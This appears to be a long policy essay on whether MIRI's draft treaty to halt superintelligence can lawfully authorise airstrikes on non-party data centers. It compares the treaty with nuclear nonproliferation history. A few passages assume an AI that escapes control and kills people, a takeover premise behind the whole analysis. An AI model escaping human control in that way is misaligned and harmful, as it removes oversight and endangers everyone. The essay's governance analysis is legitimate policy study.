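Scher and colleagues note that similar agreements often leave military action implicit, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no article on it. They give two reasons for including one in their draft. The first is that "this deterrence regime is core to the effectiveness of the agreement", and a threat deters better when everyone knows the terms. The second is that putting the power in writing allows the agreement to limit it. Governments that bomb each other's facilities without a treaty have not committed to making a public statement or holding a review.

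The second reason seems stronger than the first. Article XII says that a party "may" act, and Article I obliges the others only to help or not to interfere. The text therefore tells a holdout that the members would permit an attack, but not that one would happen. The holdout would still have to guess what Washington or Beijing would do, much as it would without the article.

Writing the threat into the treaty also makes ratification harder. A government that wanted to join would have to ask its parliament to accept that a neighbour may bomb its data centers on evidence the neighbour has judged for itself. Some countries that would accept inspections might refuse that, and each refusal would add another non-party.

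### What a non-party has promised

The promise not to retaliate is most valuable when it binds countries other than the one attacked. China, for example, has had a defence treaty with North Korea since 1961. If China and the United States joined the agreement and American aircraft destroyed a North Korean data center, China would have promised not to retaliate. That would matter a great deal, because the reaction of other great powers is among the worst dangers of any such strike.

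A party that is the target has made the same promise, but the promise covers only actions that meet the article's requirements. A government whose data center has been attacked will say that the promise doesn't apply, because the evidence was bad or sanctions should have come first.

If North Korea never joined the agreement, the agreement would not bind it, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties a treaty creates no obligations for a state that hasn't accepted them. Article XII obscures this by referring to non-parties that act "in violation of" articles they never agreed to. Unless Russia had joined, it would also be free to respond to military action against North Korea, with which it signed a defence pact in 2024.

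The country under attack might have the better legal case. An airstrike is an armed attack on any definition, so that country could claim the same right of self-defence that its attackers would claim under Article XII, and could ask its allies for help. When Iran bombed data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, a legal analysis on the website Just Security concluded that the bombardment "undeniably initiated an international armed conflict" with both countries, whether or not Iran was justified. In an armed conflict, the laws of war permit attacks only on military objectives, and a commercial data center that trains a chatbot may not qualify.

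### The claim of self-defence

Article XII begins by invoking Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence, and adds that the scale and speed of the threat from ASI may require states to act pre-emptively. The drafters describe themselves as "not well-versed in international law" in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website.

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the use of force. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, a legal study of sabotaging China's AI data, lists self-defence, Security Council authorisation and the other state's consent as exceptions. It describes self-defence as lawful only against an actual or imminent armed attack.

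The Charter's ban on force also covers threats, so a holdout could complain before any attack. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that threatening force is unlawful wherever using it would be. A published policy of striking non-parties might therefore breach the Charter even if it deterred everyone and no strike ever took place. The parties can't fix this by agreeing among themselves that Protective Actions are not aggression, because the Charter prevails over other treaties.

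Consent might legally justify Protective Actions against parties to the agreement. By joining, a state arguably accepts such actions on its own soil, much as members of the African Union have accepted that the Union may intervene to stop genocide. Lawyers dispute whether a state can consent so far in advance, and whether it can withdraw its consent once an attack has been launched. The argument is weaker for a country that has left under Article XV, and it doesn't apply to one that never joined.

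Against a non-party, the draft depends on self-defence. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves that right "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers read this literally. Others also allow force against an imminent attack, often citing the standard that the American statesman Daniel Webster set out after British forces destroyed the steamboat Caroline in 1837. Under that standard, the need for force must be instant and overwhelming, with no other means available and no time to deliberate. Training a large model doesn't fit either reading well. The run may last for weeks, the model may turn out harmless, and ASI may still be years away, so most Protective Actions would be preventive.

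It is also unclear who the attacker would be. A company that trains a model isn't attacking anyone. If its AI later escaped control and killed people, its makers would not have intended this and would probably die too. The draft describes ASI as a threat to all parties, but under the Charter the Security Council deals with threats to the peace, and individual states may defend themselves only against attacks.

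The drafters' best argument is that imminence should depend on when the last chance to act comes, rather than on how soon the harm would occur. Some lawyers already say this about terrorism. If nobody can stop an ASI once it exists, the last chance comes earlier, possibly during a training run. This reasoning seems right, but applying it requires evidence that the particular run might produce ASI. The draft replaces that evidence with a presumption based on the number of computing operations, which a court, or a government outside the agreement, would have no reason to accept.

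Governments have stretched self-defence before. Senaratne and Mahingoda argue that the Bush doctrine and Israel's Begin doctrine, which dates from the Osirak raid, turned self-defence from a narrow exception into a broad licence for preventive force. They think this damaged the law, so a coalition could cite the practice but would get little support from their argument. *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity* defends force against some threats that are not yet imminent, a position described in its abstract as "highly provocative". Part of the reasoning is that intelligent machines would change how states judge whether force is necessary, so the paper would be an odd source to cite in support of a treaty against advanced AI.

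The notes to Article XII also rely on precedents, including the sabotage and bombing of Iran's nuclear program and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. Scher and colleagues say that precedents show a measure is feasible, but not that it will work. Precedents also don't show that a measure is lawful. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* concludes that neither self-defence nor Security Council authority provided a legal basis for the American operation against Iran in 2026. Iran and Iraq had also both joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so their position differed from that of a country that had never signed the relevant treaty.

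Some of the measures in Article XII may not need justification under Article 51. According to the Lieber Institute study, poisoning a rival's training data would probably not count as a use of force, though malware that physically wrecked thousands of chips might. A coalition could probably slow a holdout considerably before resorting to the measures that are hardest to defend legally.

The target might also be a private company in a country that won't control it. Under a contested doctrine, a state that has suffered an attack may strike an armed group inside another country whose government is unwilling or unable to stop the group. Terranova (2023), in the Georgetown Journal of International Law, suggested removing the "unable" part, which would protect governments that are willing to act but lack the means. Both versions apply only in response to an armed attack, and an AI company hasn't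 made one.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the precautionary principle already obliges states to act against severe risks to human health without waiting for conclusive evidence, and to cooperate in doing so. If that is correct, a country that let its companies race toward ASI could be breaking the law even if it had signed no treaty. Other states could then take countermeasures, such as suspending a trade agreement. The law on countermeasures excludes force, so the argument supports sanctions against a holdout but not airstrikes.

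New law could add to those duties. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) calls for urgent international efforts to regulate AI. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that outsiders can verify and audit constraints on how companies develop frontier models. If nearly all governments came to follow such rules because they believed the law required it, the rules could become customary law and bind most states that had never signed a treaty. A coalition would then have a much stronger complaint against a holdout, but it would still have no right to bomb it.

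### Going through the Security Council

The Security Council could solve both of the draft's legal problems. It can authorise force against a threat to the peace without waiting for an armed attack, and its decisions bind every member of the United Nations, including those that rejected the AI agreement. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto. Since the United States and China would lead the coalition, it would have to persuade the other three permanent members, Russia, Britain and France, at least to abstain.

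The Security Council might well authorise force against a holdout with no nuclear weapons and no powerful ally, if the great powers were as frightened as the draft assumes. It voted unanimously for sanctions on North Korea in 2006, though it kept to non-military measures. It would not authorise force against a state that Russia chose to protect.

The draft lists an appeal to the Council among the steps that normally come before a Protective Action, but a party whose appeal fails may still strike. Scher and colleagues could have required the Council's approval for strikes on non-parties. That would have made the treaty lawful, but it would also have let any permanent member block such strikes with a veto, which people who expect a single ASI to kill everyone would consider a bad trade.

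It might be more honest for supporters to say that the coalition would break the Charter if it had to. NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 without the Council's authority, and an independent commission later judged the campaign illegal but legitimate. But supporters who said this would have to give up Yudkowsky's defense of the threat of force, which compares it to law, because it is hard to present a strike as law enforcement when the most basic law between states forbids it.

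### Deterring holdouts or defeating them

MIRI's governance team described the agreement quite differently in *The Coalition* (2025), an essay published in the same month as the draft. The essay compares the agreement to wartime alliances between rivals, such as the one between the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Hitler, or the truce in which China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. It describes such coalitions as "not about deterring threats, but about defeating them".

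The author imagines a world in which either the United States or China is fairly confident that ASI would kill everyone, and the other has enough doubts to hesitate. Some other governments and companies still want to build it, tempted by unlimited wealth and power. The author thinks that enough of them "cannot be deterred", or at least that frightened governments will suspect so, and that the coalition must therefore make it impossible for anyone to build ASI.

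This is hard to reconcile with the notes on Article XII, in which the same team calls the threat of force a deterrence regime and expects it to work even on people who wrongly believe that ASI would benefit them. The essay's author thinks such people cannot be deterred.

The two accounts are partly compatible. A ruler who expects ASI to bring unlimited power may not be deterred by sanctions or even the risk of war. But the same ruler might not spend billions on a data center that the coalition was certain to destroy before it had produced anything. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, because the threat works by making the attempt pointless. It requires a coalition that can find nearly every site and destroy it in time, so preparing to deter such a ruler is much the same as preparing to defeat one. But the essay implies that the coalition would bomb sites more often than the draft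 suggests.

The essay's author also finds the comparison with nuclear nonproliferation incomplete. Nonproliferation tries to keep a weapon from spreading beyond the states that already have it, especially to terrorists. The AI agreement would stop everyone, including superpowers and large companies, from creating the dangerous technology. The author would still borrow several of nonproliferation's tools, such as export controls, monitoring, inducements and "the threat of enforcement".

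All this weakens the parity reply. Nuclear nonproliferation mostly tries to dissuade states, and it has survived several failures. If MIRI's essay is right, some holdouts to an AI halt will ignore every threat, and the coalition will have to attack them. A person can therefore consistently support nonproliferation and oppose the halt. A footnote to Article I of the draft widens the difference, since it treats even one ASI outside the agreement as comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange.

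Hitler's Germany and imperial Japan had invaded other countries before the wartime alliances formed, so hardly anyone doubts that the allies were defending themselves. A holdout with a data center has invaded nobody, so the comparison with those alliances doesn't support the reply. It would if the enemy were a "country of geniuses in a data center", as the essay's author suggests picturing it, but by the time such an enemy existed, the agreement would already have failed. Before then, the coalition would be bombing an ordinary country that disagreed about the risk.

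The nuclear comparison still holds up fairly well for export controls, inspections and sanctions, and MIRI continued to use it in its May 2026 summary of the draft. Supporters can use it to defend most of the agreement. To defend airstrikes on a non-party, they would have to show that the danger is grave enough, and the evidence about the targeted data center strong enough, to justify attacking a country that has attacked no one.

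## The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: how much of it rests on force

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today nine have them. Many people give much of the credit to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970 and which supporters of an AI halt often cite as a precedent.

The treaty allows the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China to keep their nuclear weapons because each had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. These five promise to negotiate towards disarmament, and all other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. Almost every country has joined.

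### What happens to a country that breaks the treaty

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance through inspections and accounting known as safeguards. Members without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, review the records and install seals and cameras. If the figures don't add up and the country can't explain why, the agency's 35-country board can find it in breach and report it to the UN Security Council. The agency has few penalties of its own. It can withdraw technical help, ask for its equipment back and suspend the country's privileges as a member.

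The Security Council may then impose sanctions, authorise force or do nothing. It has never authorised force over a breach of this treaty. The treaty has no article on military action or any other punishment. A member can leave on three months' notice if it says its supreme interests are at stake. MIRI's draft allows withdrawal on the same grounds.

North Korea went through this procedure twice. It joined the treaty in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. They found signs that it had extracted more plutonium than it had declared, and when the agency asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea gave notice that it was leaving. The board reported the case to the Security Council, which asked North Korea to reconsider, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it took effect. In January 2003 it left. The board reported it again within weeks, but the Council imposed no sanctions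 until October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test.

The board doesn't report every violator. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a little uranium and separated a little plutonium, and the board expressed serious concern but took no further action. Kaplow (2015) argues that governments deciding whether to punish a violator look at which other security agreements it has joined, as a sign of its intentions. South Korea had joined most of them, so its experiments looked like a lapse. Its alliance with the United States probably also helped.

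Article XII of MIRI's draft would let any party attack a violator without a vote. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted more than fifty years without a similar provision. It instead has a slow route to sanctions, which any permanent member of the Security Council can block.

### Why most countries comply

The treaty recognises its members' right to civilian nuclear power in return for their promise, and asks countries with the technology to share it. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb, but *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) argues that countries with nuclear energy programs are no more likely than others to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. The programs attract monitoring, and they leave a country with more to lose from sanctions. Permitted AI could play the same role in a halt, because a country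 that ran its hospitals and banks on monitored, imported chips would be reluctant to provoke its suppliers.

Export controls make cheating slower and more expensive. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts sales of sensitive equipment. The controls had serious gaps at first. In a review of Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb* in *ISSF Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), the historian Jayita Sarkar points out that the United States struggled throughout the 1970s and 1980s to control the nuclear trade. It argued with exporters that included its own allies France and West Germany. A coalition that controlled chip production would start from a stronger position, since far fewer companies can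 make advanced chips than could make centrifuge parts.

The American promise to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan also helped, though it is hard to say how much the promise itself achieved. In *ISSF Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), the historian Hal Brands asks whether front-line allies were reassured by the promise or by the American troops on their soil.

Some countries don't want the bomb. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro, 2016), a study of why states build nuclear weapons, opens with a remark by Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister in the early 1980s: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." His own navy was secretly working on uranium enrichment at the time, so the remark may not fully describe Brazil's intentions. But Brazil never built a bomb, and in 1991 it set up mutual inspections with Argentina, its main rival.

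In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Coe and Vaynman argue that most states will forgo nuclear weapons if they can expect their rivals to do the same. During the Cold War, the two superpowers made that expectation reasonable by jointly coercing the few states that resisted. This coercion was feasible only because most states complied voluntarily. They support the theory with a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or broke it.

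If they are right, nonproliferation rests only partly on coercion. Without any coercion, states that would have held back might have started to worry about their neighbours, but no amount of it would have been enough without widespread consent. MIRI's draft has the same structure, with the United States and China as the superpowers, and it would need the same consent.

The superpowers also had a reason to cooperate. If Washington let its allies have the bomb, Moscow would do the same for its own, and both would lose influence over their allies. Leopoldo Nuti, another historian in Maddux and Macdonald's forum, gives more weight to Soviet fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany and to the rough balance between the superpowers' arsenals. Either way, the shared interest came before the treaty. Daley makes a similar point about AI, writing that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in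 restraint where none exists".

### The countries that got the bomb anyway

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, so they did not violate it by building nuclear weapons. They are the nearest nuclear equivalent of a state that refuses to join an AI halt. Nobody bombed them to stop them, though several governments considered it. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes plans and near misses going back to the Second World War.

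Egypt had plans to destroy Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site, during the crisis of 1967. Iraq fired missiles at Dimona in 1991, but they landed far from it, and Israel had long since built its weapons. Indira Gandhi and later Rajiv Gandhi, as prime ministers of India, explored a joint raid with Israel on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta. Indira Gandhi approved a plan but called it off at the last minute. According to Fuhrmann, India held back partly because its officials feared international condemnation. In 1984, Pakistan considered attacking Indian nuclear sites.

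The United States opposed all three programs but sometimes put other interests first. It imposed sanctions on Pakistan in the late 1970s but needed its help after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Defence Secretary Harold Brown said the United States still objected to the nuclear program but would "set that aside for the time being". Research by Rabinowitz and Miller, which Maddux and Macdonald discuss, found that once Israel, Pakistan and South Africa had gone ahead, American officials pressed them to hide their weapons and not to test them. India and Pakistan both tested in 1998. In 2008 the suppliers' group let India buy civilian nuclear technology without joining the treaty.

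This record offers little support for a policy of striking non-members. The governments that considered such strikes were mostly regional enemies of the target. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union asked the United States to help attack a South African nuclear plant. The United States refused, and South Africa went on to build six bombs. It later dismantled them and joined the treaty.

North Korea is a better case for supporters of military enforcement, because it was a member of the treaty and the United States came close to attacking it. In 1994 it began removing fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon, and could have extracted enough plutonium from them for several bombs. William Perry, then the American defence secretary, later said that he and his colleagues "were prepared to risk a war to stop it". South Korea had seriously considered raiding the site as early as 1991.

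The United States could have destroyed the reactor. But Seoul is within range of North Korean artillery, and American commanders estimated that a war would cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first 90 days. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang that June, and by October North Korea had agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium program in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The freeze lasted about eight years.

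Supporters of a halt could argue that the threat of war made the deal possible. Perhaps it did, though the deal also offered North Korea much of what it wanted. North Korea probably had at most one or two crude bombs in 1994, and its artillery was enough to make a strike look too dangerous. This is more awkward for supporters of a halt, because an AI holdout might also be able to deter an attack without nuclear weapons.

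### South Korea and Taiwan

The United States had more success with its allies. After it withdrew one of its two infantry divisions from South Korea in 1971, President Park Chung-hee began a secret weapons program and arranged to buy a plutonium extraction plant from France. American officials warned Seoul that the purchase would endanger loans for its power reactors and the wider security relationship. South Korea cancelled it in January 1976. Taiwan started its own program after China's first nuclear test in 1964. American pressure stopped the work in the late 1970s, and again in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected with evidence that it had resumed.

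Both countries gave in because they depended on the United States, which sold them weapons and nuclear fuel and protected them from much stronger enemies. In a sense this leverage came from armed force, but the United States was threatening to withdraw its protection, not to attack. Someone who thinks bombing a data center would be monstrous could still accept telling an ally that it can't have both a forbidden AI program and American protection.

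Miller also argues that the pressure worked because it took South Korea and Taiwan by surprise. Both began their programs before Congress passed laws in the 1970s that made American sanctions much more likely. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer in the roundtable by Saunders and colleagues, isn't sure this fits Taiwan. Taiwan may have believed the threats but carried on because it expected the United States to abandon it anyway, or because it thought it could keep the program hidden.

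The same method could keep most American allies inside an AI halt. It wouldn't work on China, and it would have worked on North Korea only if China had been willing to apply it. A coalition led by both Washington and Beijing would have leverage over many more countries than Washington had in the 1970s, which is an argument for the structure of MIRI's draft.

### What the statistics show about sanctions

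Miller's article *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) tests the effectiveness of American sanctions using a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 and a separate data set of sanctions episodes. According to figures in his later book, sanctions stopped only three of 22 nuclear programs that had already started, or about 14%.

But a count of programs under way leaves out the governments that never started one. Matthew Fuhrmann, who also reviewed the book for Saunders and colleagues, compares this to judging speed limits by the number of tickets police write, without counting the drivers who slow down. Governments that depend on the United States can foresee the penalties, so they don't start a program. Those that start one anyway tend to be isolated or determined, and sanctions rarely persuade them to stop. In his dissertation, Miller (2014) found that dependence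 on the United States made a state less likely to pursue nuclear weapons after the sanctions policy began in the late 1970s, and that this deterrent effect largely explains the fall in new programs.

"Largely" may be too strong. Congress passed its laws at about the time the suppliers' group began restricting exports, and only a few years after the treaty came into force. Macdonald doubts anyone can cleanly separate these effects. Fuhrmann suspects that Miller's comparison of the years before and after 1976 may credit American law with some of what the treaty did. But Miller found much the same pattern after accounting for which countries had joined the treaty, so sanctions probably deter some countries, though nobody knows how many.

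Another reason threats often fail against a government that has already made up its mind, according to *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025), is that the government expects to suffer whether or not it complies. The usual explanation is that the target thinks the threat is a bluff, but Pauly thinks the target often believes it. He counts at least 21 occasions on which states threatened sanctions or force to uphold nonproliferation, and notes that American threats of all kinds have succeeded only 18%, 29% or 31% of the time, by different counts.

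South Africa's leaders concluded that giving up the bomb would bring no relief from sanctions while apartheid continued. Libya's ruler, Muammar Qaddafi, feared that Britain and the United States would disarm him and attack anyway. The 2003 invasion of Iraq increased this fear, and he asked for assurances before he gave up his weapons programs later that year. In 2011, British and American aircraft helped overthrow him.

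A future AI holdout will remember that Qaddafi gave up his nuclear program and was later overthrown. MIRI's draft promises that an attack will stop once the target has given up its chips or ended the dangerous work, which is the kind of assurance Pauly recommends. The promise would be more believable if the coalition had no other quarrel with the target. Miller (2019) similarly advises governments to lift nuclear sanctions promptly once they have a deal, and sometimes to put the nuclear question ahead of their other disputes.

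### What the statistics show about attacks

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that three things made this more likely: a history of violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the target, and divergent foreign policies. The estimate for past conflict was nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and other researchers got the same result in 2020 using the original data and code.

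Military strikes on nuclear facilities have been rare outside wars. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) counted only two in peacetime since 1941, both by Israel, on Iraq in 1981 and on Syria in 2007. The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 have made that count out of date. Horschig's data for *Turning a Blind Eye*, which cover preventive attacks on nuclear programs from 1942 to 2023, show that such attacks have become more frequent and that assassinations are the most common kind, followed by airstrikes.

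In Fuhrmann's survey, the only non-nuclear states whose nuclear sites were attacked were undemocratic, although democracies such as Australia and India had also considered building the bomb or built it. Fuhrmann suggests that Israel left Algeria's nuclear plants alone partly because the two countries had never fought a major war. A government's risk of attack depends less on whether it breaks the rules than on whether it has a powerful enemy. These attacks therefore fall far short of Yudkowsky's ideal of force that anyone can predict and avoid by obeying a rule.

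One result from Fuhrmann and Kreps's 2010 study seems to favour supporters of a halt. Neither the prospect of retaliation nor that of condemnation deterred attackers who felt threatened enough. Yet Fuhrmann's own survey includes India's fear of condemnation over Kahuta, and American fears about the consequences of attacking China in the 1960s and North Korea in 1994. The discrepancy may arise because the study treats seriously considering an attack and carrying one out as the same outcome. Fear of retaliation may often stop leaders from carrying out an attack even if it rarely stops them from planning one. The study also covers only attacks on states without nuclear weapons, so we can't infer from it how Washington would treat a nuclear-armed holdout.

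The threat of bombing can't explain most nuclear restraint. Sweden, Australia and Brazil all considered or explored nuclear weapons and gave them up, and none had much reason to expect an air raid. The threat might still deter countries that never appear in the data, as Miller argues sanctions do. Nobody can rule this out, and it may well be true of weak states with strong enemies.

Coercion is common in nonproliferation, but states have rarely used military force, and then mostly against their own enemies. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not provide for bombing non-members, and three of them have kept their nuclear weapons without being attacked over them.

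### How many failures a halt could survive

The nuclear regime could leave those countries alone because the world can live with a few more nuclear powers. Another nuclear power is dangerous, but other countries can deter it, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Supporters of an AI halt think nobody could deter an uncontrolled ASI once it existed, so the halt would have to stop every project that might produce one.

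Stopping every government is a much harder standard. Suppose ten governments want to build ASI during a halt, and the coalition has a 90% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. The chance that it stops all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. To have a 90% chance of stopping all ten, it would need about a 99% chance of stopping each one. Nonproliferation has never been close to that reliable.

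One failure can also make others more likely. Kaplow, using data on weapons programs from 1968 to 2010, found that members of the nuclear regime were more likely to pursue the bomb when others had committed more violations recently. India's program was a large part of Pakistan's reason for having one. An AI halt might unravel faster, because some governments expect that whichever country builds ASI first will gain a permanent advantage.

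Supporters can fairly reply that this exaggerates what counts as a failure. North Korea breached the system when it left the treaty, but the system failed only when North Korea tested a bomb nearly four years later. Similarly, a country could refuse to join an AI halt, or train a model somewhat above the limit, without coming close to ASI. The coalition would only have to stop it before it built ASI. A shortage of chips might keep the number of serious contenders well below ten, and might give the coalition years to negotiate with each.

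It is hard to tell how close a weapons program is to succeeding. Bas and Coe modelled a state that can see only part of a rival's nuclear program. If the two can't reach a deal, the watching state waits until a bomb seems imminent and then attacks. Sometimes it waits too long and the rival gets the bomb, and sometimes it starts a war over a program that was further behind than it thought. Nuclear inspectors know roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, but nobody knows how much computation ASI needs, and the amount falls as training methods improve. A coalition that can't risk a single surprise would have to attack early, and would therefore attack more projects that were never going to succeed.

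Enforcing an AI halt would also require attacks in cases where the nuclear powers held back. The United States tolerated the bomb in Israel because Israel was a friend, and in Pakistan because it needed Pakistan's help. It let North Korea keep its reactor because a war would have been terrible. If one artificial superintelligence (ASI) would kill everyone, none of these reasons would justify leaving a data center standing. If the world could survive a rogue ASI or two, a halt could tolerate failures much as the nuclear treaty does, and the comparison would be a good one, but there would also be much less reason to use military force.

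## Iraq, 1981 to 2003: a bombed reactor, forced inspections and a mistaken war

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty early but still spent years trying to build a bomb. Between 1981 and 2003, other countries bombed one of its reactors, used threats to get inspectors into its weapons sites, and invaded to remove weapons Iraq no longer had. Each use of force changed how much outsiders could see of Iraq's programs, and the next decision depended on what they could see.

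### The raid on Osirak

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor, which the French called Osirak. Iraq had wanted a different type, able to make enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year, but France refused to supply it. *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) reports that Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, still called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon".

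Israel first tried diplomacy, then sabotage. Its agents damaged the reactor's core in a French warehouse in 1979, and may have murdered scientists who worked on the project. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s dropped sixteen 2,000-pound bombs on the nearly finished reactor, at the Tuwaitha nuclear centre near Baghdad. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to Fields's *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Israel had to act at once because "later may be too late, perhaps forever", a remark that CNAS, an American think tank, revisited in *Before Attacking Iran, Israel Should Learn from Its 1981 Strike on Iraq* (2012).

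Twelve days after the raid, all fifteen members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted for *Resolution 487* (1981), which condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter but imposed no sanctions. The resolution also noted that Israel had never joined the treaty. Iraq had joined, and the reactor Israel bombed was under international safeguards.

Begin said that within about four years Saddam would have had three to five bombs. Whether he was right depended on how much plutonium the reactor could make. Even a sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms. Reiter collects estimates of the reactor's yearly output that range from 1 kilogram (the CIA) to 8 (the Israelis), with the Iraqis at 2 and the French at 4. If nobody noticed, Iraq would have needed to run the reactor for between about seven months and five years to make enough plutonium for one bomb.

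Somebody probably would have noticed if Iraq had diverted plutonium from the reactor. French technicians worked there every day, and IAEA inspectors visited regularly. Diverting enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. It would also have used up fuel unusually fast, and France could have stopped supplying the fuel.

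### Whether the raid bought time

Amos Yadlin flew one of the eight planes (Israel Hayom, *Israel marks 40 years since famed raid*, 2021) and later headed Israel's military intelligence. In *The Begin Doctrine* (2018), he concedes that destroying a reactor delays a determined government by only a few years and sometimes makes it try harder. But a delay gives other events time to intervene, and in Iraq they did. Reiter discusses Jeremy Tamsett's argument that losing Osirak forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriching uranium. That proved very difficult, and Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991.

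Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, agrees that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower technical route, but concludes that it also set off a secret weapons program that hadn't existed before. The evidence comes from new Iraqi sources, including interviews with Jafar Dhia Jafar, the physicist who came to run the program. Saddam had told aides before the raid that he needed nuclear weapons, but Braut-Hegghammer calls the work at that time "both directionless and disorganized", with no steady political direction and Jafar in detention.

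In September 1981 Saddam brought Jafar back and told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. Jafar persuaded him to stay in the treaty as cover, saying, "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them." According to figures Reiter cites, the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Those numbers are suspiciously round, and some of Reiter's Iraqi witnesses contradict one another on other points, but there is little doubt that the program expanded. American investigators who searched Iraq after 2003 also wrote that losing the reactor and failing to replace it "compelled the Iraqis to pursue a more clandestine uranium enrichment program", in a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005).

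Outsiders missed Iraq's nuclear weapon program. The State Department's intelligence branch warned in August 1981 that Iraq might try to evade inspectors, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021). But two years after the raid, the CIA's *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983) still reported "no identifiable nuclear weapon program in Iraq".

The raid probably delayed Iraq's bomb program only a little. Osirak was a poor source of plutonium, and by 1991 Iraqi scientists still hadn't worked out how to build a weapon from any material. Reiter may trust inspectors too much, since the IAEA kept visiting Tuwaitha through the 1980s without noticing the secret enrichment research there. But France's control of the fuel didn't depend on inspectors. Jafar expected to have enough enriched uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994, but Saddam's decision to invade Kuwait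 in 1990 stopped him. Yadlin is right that a delay leaves room for luck, but a government can't count on its enemy starting and losing a war.

In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of a strike depends on how advanced the target's nuclear program is. A country that has barely begun may find rebuilding too expensive, while one that can already make its own nuclear material may speed up its program. Syria fits the first case, since it never rebuilt the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007.

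Something similar could happen in an AI halt. A country that had imported a single cluster and couldn't replace the chips might give up after an airstrike, but one that made its own chips would be more likely to rebuild in small, hidden sites. If that country had joined the agreement, it might stay in, as Iraq did, to learn what inspectors look for.

Yadlin also says that a government can safely bomb a reactor only before it starts running, when other countries have the least reason to believe in the threat. Data centers pose the same problem, because once a dangerous model exists, its owners can copy it elsewhere. Yadlin's account of the Syrian strike raises a difficulty for MIRI's draft treaty, which requires an attacker to publish its reasons. Israel kept quiet about the strike, and Yadlin thinks this spared Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, from having to retaliate. A public statement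 may reassure a government that fears invasion, but it also keeps that government from pretending that nothing happened.

### Inspections under threat

An American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in February 1991. Its bombers hit parts of Iraq's nuclear program but missed others because the coalition didn't know about them. Bennett Ramberg, in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, argues that only inspectors with the power to dismantle the program could eliminate what remained.

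As part of the ceasefire, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and kept trade sanctions in place until it did. The IAEA handled the nuclear program, and a new UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, handled the rest. By March 1998, according to UNSCOM (1998), its inspectors had supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, 38,537 chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agent and the whole of Al-Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons plant. The IAEA shipped the last of Iraq's highly enriched uranium to Russia in 1994. Inspectors also destroyed 16 buildings used for nuclear weapons work, according to the Project on Defense Alternatives.

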